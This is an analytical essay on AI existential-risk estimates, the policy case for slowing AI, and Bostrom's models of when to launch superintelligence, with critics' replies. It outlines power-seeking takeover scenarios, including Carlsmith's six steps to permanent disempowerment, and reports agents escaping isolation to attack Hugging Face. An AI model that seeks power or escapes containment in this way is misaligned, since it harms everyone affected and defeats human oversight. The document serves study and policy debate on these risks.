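In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to the newest large survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. They could favour this out of concern for jobs or elections rather than fear of catastrophe. For researchers' probability estimates, the usual source is still a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result for the survey's most direct question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

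The gap between those two figures comes from a minority with very high estimates. Most reports quote the median, but the mean may matter more for a decision. Someone who trusted all the respondents equally would have to average their probabilities, which gives 16%.

Critics say the survey itself leaned towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported this complaint from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, among others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its staff used four wordings, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but not to the broader complaint that a questionnaire full of questions about extinction makes people think of extinction.

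A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. A further 4% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk. The results show that the field has other concerns, but they don't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still answer "misinformation" because it is happening now. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry, although most insure against it.

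The most careful recent forecasts come from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers their forecasts of a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

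| Who answered | The outcome they judged | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Audience before a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI development is "unimpeded" | About 50% |

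The Harvard audience chose to attend an evening about existential risk, so its answer mostly reflects who attends such events. The panel's figures include disasters from which humanity would recover and leave out a loss of control in which nobody dies, so they don't measure existential catastrophe. The comparison between the two scenarios is more informative. Even forecasters who disagreed about the level of risk agreed that rapid progress raises it by leaving society less time to adapt.

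Prominent individuals tend to give higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, estimates the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says he does not mean the figure to be precise. It reflects several fundamental disputes about AI safety that are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He concludes that governments should act without waiting for an answer, and that the time to pause is now.

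Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, declined to give a probability in his Toronto lecture in November 2026. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that he said the probability is credible enough that people need to prepare, whether it is 5%, 50% or 90%. Two months earlier, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

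Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). A senior Anthropic researcher also gave a figure above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Scher and colleagues collect older estimates of 20% from Bengio and 10–25% from Amodei, both for outcomes described only as catastrophic. These estimates are not a fair sample, because journalists seek out people with striking views. They also refer to different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean any permanent loss of power.

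*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who worried least were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it is just as possible that people who already worry are more likely to learn them, so this finding doesn't settle which experts are right.

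### Six guesses multiplied together

Most of these estimates come without an explanation of how they were calculated. An exception is Carlsmith's in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands strategy and has advanced abilities | 65% |
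| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1%. In May 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures cover only AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes, so they exclude the risk of someone, such as a cultist, using an obedient AI to cause harm.

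Yudkowsky calls the danger in this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who list many steps tend to give each a moderate probability, because a number like 97% feels overconfident, and the product of many moderate probabilities is always small. They also forget how much they would have learned by the time they reached a late step. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. But a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than expected, and should be favoured to clear the fifth. Listing the steps of a single route can also hide other routes to the same outcome.

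Carlsmith's numbers are conditional probabilities, so multiplying them is valid, but they may be off if he didn't fully imagine each condition being met. Small errors change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to every step, with the last capped at 100%, raises it to 12.7%, while subtracting ten lowers it to 1.6%. When Carlsmith used his own high and low guesses, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

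The fallacy can also mislead pessimists. If survival required six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving. Whichever outcome an author breaks into steps will look unlikely.

### Whether anyone should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They argue that forecasters have no past superintelligences to count, as an insurer counts accidents, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics that helps astronomers work out the chance of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record, and a good record with ordinary events is little evidence of skill with very rare ones. If the true chance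 of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the event will almost certainly not happen, and the usual scoring rule will barely penalise the forecaster for an estimate that was a hundred times too high.

The evidence on wording supports those who doubt that estimates of extinction risk reflect real probabilities. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of one in some number. If people really had a probability in mind, the wording would not change it by a factor of 750,000. A better theory may not be on the way either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, which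 AI companies are now starting to pursue.

Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to supply the usual remedy, a detailed account of how the disaster would happen. Any route people can describe didn't take a superintelligence to find. A convincing account would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And those who think of a plausible route are wisely reluctant to publish it. These are fair points, but they also make the fear harder to test, so a sceptic is entitled to discount it somewhat.

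Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5% or 50% as a measurement, but governments still need a view of the odds. A government that lets development continue because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for a low number than Irving has for a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Henry similarly says that the odds should affect how much people spend on learning to read the inner workings of AI models, but not whether they do it. This approach works well for cheap measures, but it can't settle whether to impose a worldwide prohibition, which may be sensible at 20% and absurd at 0.01%.

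### What a cut in risk is worth

Suppose a good outcome has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of 0. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% without restraint, carrying on has an expected value of 0.80. If restraint cuts the risk to 15% but the delay loses a fraction *c* of the value of a good outcome, restraint has an expected value of 0.85 × (1 − *c*). This is more than 0.80 as long as *c* is below 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.9%. In general, if restraint lowers the risk from *p* to *q*, it has the higher expected value as long as *c* is below (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

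| Risk without restraint | Risk with restraint | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| 20% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 85% | 33% |

Large stakes alone therefore do not justify a delay. A 20% chance of losing everything is no reason to delay if the risk would still be 20% afterward. Cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth more when the initial risk is higher, because people lose out from the delay only if things go well, which is then less likely. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares, who think catastrophe is nearly certain, support measures that would seem excessive to someone who put the risk at 2%.

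The expert panel put the risk at 10% in a world where AI progress happens to be rapid and 2% in one where it happens to be slow. If slowing AI down lowered the risk by that much, the formula implies that it would be worth sacrificing up to 8.2% of the value of a good outcome. But forcing a rapid world to slow down might not make it as safe as the slow one. It could even raise the risk, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead, and then slowing down would not be worthwhile even if it required no sacrifice. The risk any one party faces depends on what its rivals do, which is why Conitzer analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two parties who face the same choice.

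Counting every catastrophe as 0 is also a simplification. Someone who expected any catastrophe to leave people comfortable but powerless, and valued that half as much as a good outcome, would give up only about 2.9% to cut the risk from 20% to 15%. The size of *c* depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence gives very different answers for people alive today and for all future generations.

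Waiting has extra value because a government can still allow superintelligence later but cannot reverse that decision once it has been made. Economists call this option value, and Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Suppose building superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is worth 0, and is otherwise worth 1, while never building it is worth 0.3. Building at once is then worth 0.80. If a delay would reveal for certain whether building would end in catastrophe, and superintelligence would be built only if it would not, waiting is worth 0.80 × (1 − *c*) + 0.20 × 0.3, where *c* is the fraction of a good outcome's value lost to the delay. Waiting is better whenever *c* is below 7.5%, even though the delay has made no system safer.

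All of that gain comes from learning the answer in time, and Irving doubts that anyone will. If he is right, the main justification for a pause has to be that it makes systems safer.

### Precaution in a weak and a strong form

When the worst case is extinction, many people prefer to appeal to the precautionary principle instead of calculating. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. The Declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This is hard to reject, and it answers the objection that nobody has proved superintelligence dangerous. But it recommends only cost-effective measures, and finding out which measures are cost-effective requires that same calculation.

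The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does this by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely. This demand has a precedent in drug regulation, where a company must produce evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run, whereas nobody has devised a test that would show that a superintelligence is safe.

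The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle: it rules out every option. Any course of action, including inaction and regulation, carries some threat of serious harm. A prohibition might cause deaths by delaying cures, or let a government that ignored it develop superintelligence without rivals. If the prohibition's supporters had to prove that neither would happen, the principle would rule out the prohibition too.

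The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes to avoid this problem by limiting the strong form to a narrow set of cases. Following John Rawls, he would have people choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain above that minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, superintelligence meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is much less clear. A healthy thirty-year-old might give up the benefits for a decade without much regret, but someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure would not.

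The principle also applies only if one of the options avoids the unacceptable outcomes. A delay of a few years probably does, because humanity as a whole could recover from most of the losses, though the people who die in the meantime could not. A prohibition that became permanent, or that ended in a world war, might not. So the principle supports a temporary, reversible restraint much better than an open-ended one. Boudry's complaint about the principle's record with genetically modified crops and nuclear power is somewhat weaker here, since neither threatened to end humanity. But it is still a warning that precaution can do great harm when the feared danger never comes.

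### Pascal's mugger

Critics also object that the argument depends entirely on the size of the stakes. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, promising to come back the next day and repay him many times over by magic. Pascal thinks this almost impossible, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until its expected value, even at the tiny probability Pascal assigns it, exceeds the value of the wallet. Pascal hands it over. His reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, and the critics say people make the same mistake when they demand enormous sacrifices to avoid a remote chance of extinction.

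The objection has some force against an argument that combines a probability of one in a trillion with trillions of future lives. Philosophers who would ignore very small probabilities disagree about the threshold. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which such men did not worry about. Bradley Monton has more recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Engineers take seriously probabilities far below Buffon's threshold. Aviation authorities require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody raises this objection against them.

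The objection does not apply if the probability is 1% or more. The median answers from the AI researchers in 2023 and the expert panel in 2026 are all above 1%, although the 1 in 15 million that people gave when asked for odds is far lower. The objection also fails at 1 in 10,000, even without counting future generations, because that chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. It starts to become serious somewhere below one in a million, at least against costly policies, because the expected deaths among people now alive fall to a few thousand and the case for those policies depends increasingly on how many people might live in the future.

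Whether an action is justified depends on how much it changes the risk. A campaign might ask for money from someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20%, but lower that risk by only one in a trillion. That person could reasonably feel they were being offered Pascal's wager. Governments considering whether to slow the whole industry are in a different position, because a policy that worked could lower the risk by whole percentage points.

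## What delay costs, in lives and in future value

Premise 4 of the case for restraint is that delay improves the odds of a good outcome by enough to outweigh the harm it does. The most obvious harm is to the people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses those deaths to argue for launching superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of catastrophe. The argument came as a surprise because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to make existential risk a subject of study.

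### Surgery or roulette

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. Bostrom instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but without it probably has only months to live, and a successful operation would bring many years of better health. It may be sensible to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for long. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive is going to die anyway, most within a few decades.

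The word "everyone" means different things in those two claims. Without superintelligence, each person now alive would die but their descendants would carry on, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no descendants. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout the paper, which counts only the interests of people who exist now and so gives no weight to that difference. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

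### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This exceeds the 40 years expected without a launch as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

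The threshold is much lower if the medical gain is smaller. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general condition uses yearly death rates and the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so launching at once is better than never launching when

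*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after launch were also twice as good, the threshold in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level, not that such a risk is acceptable. The distinction is important because an average doesn't show how the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. If only one survivor in ten received the longer life and the others kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold 77%. Nine people in ten would then be running a risk of up to 77%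 for no gain.

The 97% threshold also depends on people caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. In later versions of the model, Bostrom discounts each future year by 3%. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 years at present value, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

### When waiting stops paying

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, it may be best to wait for a while. Suppose the risk at launch, *P*, falls at a continuous rate *k*. Putting off the launch by a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by about *kP*. It also guarantees the year of ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁ as a share of the 1/*m*₁ years that people expect after a successful launch. Against this, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year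 and missing a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − *P*. Gains and losses balance when *kP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*), or

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*k* + *m*₀).

Waiting pays while the risk is above this level. If the risk starts at *P*₀, it takes ln(*P*₀/*P*) ÷ *k* years to get there.

Bostrom measures safety progress by the percentage by which risk falls each year, *g*, and converts it using *k* = −ln(1 − *g*). A 10% yearly fall gives a *k* of about 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

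| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 12 months |

Without the conversion, the waits are slightly longer, at 9.5 years for *k* = 0.1 and 4.8 years for *k* = 0.5, and there is still no wait for *k* = 0.01. The formula matches Bostrom's table except for one misprint. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4. A reader spotted the misprint in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

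In the model, the optimal wait is short when the risk falls either very quickly or very slowly. If the risk at least halves every year, it is soon so low that waiting longer gains little. If it starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year's delay cuts it by only half a percentage point. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, and that loss of 1.25 points is larger than the gain. For a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7–8% a year. If the risk never falls, an immediate launch is optimal even at a risk of 95%, because waiting doesn't make the launch any safer.

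The death rate in the model is too high for short delays. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths annually among eight billion people, over three times the real number. That rate comes from spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The formula depends on the death rate around the time of launch. At today's rate of roughly 0.8%, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20 in the 10% row, and from nothing to about 23 years in the 1% row. These waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right waits lie between these and the published ones. So even on a purely person-affecting view, there is less reason to hurry than the published numbers imply.

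Delaying superintelligence would account for only some of the 170,000 deaths a day, namely those that superintelligence would have prevented and present tools could not. A new treatment needs trials, factories and clinics before it saves many people, as Bostrom says of medical advances that come from lesser AI. Under most proposals for restraint, scientists could also keep using the AI they already have.

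### Discounting, risk aversion and old age

Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the starting risk is 50% throughout.

| Version of the model | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if it falls 10% | Wait if it falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
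| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing returns to longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of later centuries much more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. A better life after launch makes people less willing to wait, but only up to a point. With the 3% discount and risk falling 10% a year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good life after launch would be. The better that life would be, the more it matters to reach it at all, and at that level of risk waiting improves the chance of reaching it.

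The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Economists represent such caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra year adds less than the one before. Bostrom takes the curvature from studies of how people value length of life. With that curvature, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. Even with this moderate caution, the model's optimal choice in the middle column is still to launch at a risk of about 21%.

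The recommended wait barely changes from row to row when research lowers the risk quickly, but with slow progress the wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people discount the future and how good they expect it to be. So the recommendation is least stable in the situation that worries pessimists most, a high risk that research lowers only slowly.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year should want a launch within about four months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting until their death rate begins to climb. Bostrom points out that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have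 less to lose and are less able to wait.

Bostrom accepts that the best wait would be considerably longer if we assume that a person who has reached seventy has had a full life and that the young are the ones who need protection from a gamble. But he thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, who put a high value on staying alive even in poor health. Asked how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, more than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

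Ordinary medicine could change the calculation too. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Most people could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, with no greater risk of death than they now face over ten years. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper attaches no probability to such a breakthrough, although it is the obvious other way to save the same lives. Some also raised cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, a death before superintelligence was launched might not be permanent. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would make a longer wait reasonable, but noted that hardly anybody signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. The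 complaint is still fair, because ageing research reduces the number of deaths during a delay without adding to the risk of extinction. A planner who cared only about people now alive would want to know how much that research could achieve before risking their lives on superintelligence.

### Building it first and pausing afterwards

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. A more elaborate version separates the time it takes to build the system from any pause before people deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk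 starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and by the end of it the risk has fallen to about 26%.

If safety work progresses fastest once the system exists, it can make sense to build it quickly and then pause before launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would ordinarily take five years to build, and safety research during that time would cut the 50% risk by a twentieth of its current level each year. After the 1.3-year pause, it would launch 6.3 years from now at a risk of about 20%. Under the model, it is better to build the system immediately, if possible, and launch after 1.3 years at a risk of 26%.

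Using safety tests to decide when to launch works better than fixing any date in advance. Bostrom models a planner who does not know which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, the starting risk takes, and who runs a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails its test 30% of the time, so the tests identify very dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario just described, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In other scenarios, testing brings the launch forward because good results make the planner confident enough to proceed. Testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result.

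In these models, all of the catastrophic risk comes from launching the system, and none from building it and studying it in a laboratory for a year. If a superintelligence could escape, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, building it would be the dangerous step, and a pause afterwards would come too late. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that critics might liken the strategy to catching a falling knife, where grabbing slightly too early or too late ends badly. Bostrom himself lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and expects fewer of them when a leading company pauses only by using up its own head start.

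### Counting everyone who might live

On the impersonal view the conclusion is nearly the reverse, and Bostrom is also its best-known source. His paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers how many happy lives an advanced civilisation could support across the reachable universe. Every year of delay in reaching that stage loses an immense number of potential lives, but only a minute fraction of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. Extinction would lose all of them. If a good future could last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten million years, or 1% of that time.

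The two papers start from different views about who counts, so they don't contradict each other. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, already notes that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people now alive may die before advanced technology can save them.

The two views can give very different best waits under the same formula. On the impersonal view, an individual death before launch is a loss, but a tiny one compared with the whole future. The death rate that matters is the yearly chance that a war, a plague or something else permanently destroys civilisation before superintelligence arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch removes it, so *m*₀ is 0.001 and *m*₁ is zero. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years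 instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 0.9% instead of 19%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is 170 years instead of none. A higher yearly chance of catastrophe without superintelligence would shorten the wait, so the impersonal view does not always favour a long delay.

Most people's views probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and a small step away from the person-affecting view is enough to change the optimal delay. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reworked Bostrom's basic model, assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who accepted 1,008 years could wait 11 years and launch with a risk of about 6% instead of about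 19%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice allowed at least four more years of delay. It would be wasted if research made no progress, but otherwise it is a modest sacrifice for a lower chance of extinction.

The impersonal view also has awkward consequences when used alone. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Someone who took this literally could justify letting very large numbers of people die for a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects.

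### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones approaches the same trade-off through income. A planner decides how long to run a form of AI that speeds up economic growth but could wipe out humanity in any given year. Each year of AI makes people richer, which gives them more to lose. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction.

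In Jones's main example, AI produces growth of 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, this value rises by 0.1 for each year of growth. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra income declines somewhat faster, at a rate many economists find more realistic, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%.

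Higher incomes alone give a weak reason to risk extinction, at least for people who already live well, but longer lives give a stronger one. Bostrom reports that Jones found people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra purchases do, and people would be risking their lives to lengthen them. The case for an early launch therefore depends mainly on the medical advances superintelligence could bring, and only slightly on the economic gains.

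Jones's earlier *Life and Growth* (2016) treats safety as a luxury good. As a society gets richer, further consumption adds less to well-being and survival matters more, so the society may do best to restrain growth or steer inventors towards technologies that save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) used the same mechanism to argue that if humanity can already build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, faster growth could shorten this dangerous period. That could improve the odds of long-run survival, even while raising near-term risk. Whether this argument applies to superintelligence depends on whether more wealth would go into making it safe.

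### Eight billion patients

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and a refusal affects mainly the patient. Launching superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including those who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central to his reply. He says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he might think excessive, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a momentous step. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

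Delay can also harm people who have not agreed to it. A patient who would gladly take the risk of launching superintelligence, but dies while the majority waits, has no more say than a healthy person killed by someone else's launch. A majority vote would settle who decides, but it would not remove the conflict Bostrom describes between people who can wait and people who can't.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He suggests that the average person, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would ask what the questioner had been smoking rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Launching on the grounds that people misjudge their own interests, as an advocate of the model might argue, would be paternalism on an extraordinary scale. He accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim that he can swap for a modest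 one. Readers come away thinking that humanity should press ahead, but if anybody objects, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong. He argued that the model counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, though people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality and that it helps to examine the parts separately. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, but that many people also have ageing parents, and concern for them favours an earlier one.

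This is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but some of the paper's wording is bolder. Its conclusion opens by restating the person-affecting perspective, then calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without limiting the claim to that view of who counts. In the version on Bostrom's website, "it becomes clear" that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version has only "it becomes plausible".

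Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the choice of moral view decides the answer before any calculation. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that real governments take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners and spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. Habryka conceded that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but argued that they still care. He imagined asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived a happy life. The model's assumptions imply that nothing would be wrong, but practically any politician would call it a catastrophe.

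Evidence about public opinion partly supports each side. Another participant in the discussion cited a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most people, asked in the simplest way, did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed 80% of people. This fits Bostrom's claim that ordinary thinking centres on people who exist now. But more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the question drew attention to its long-term consequences, and still more did when extinction meant losing a very good future, so people do seem to care about the long-term future when prompted to consider it.

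In 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults about superintelligence. It found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or none ever, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its question was general. People might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for their own illness or their mother's. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of people whether they would accept Bostrom's bargain, which trades a stated chance of everyone's death for centuries of healthy life.

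## What extra time would buy

Bostrom's calculations assume a rate at which research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. That rate depends on what people do with the extra months. The total gain also depends on how many months a given restraint yields.

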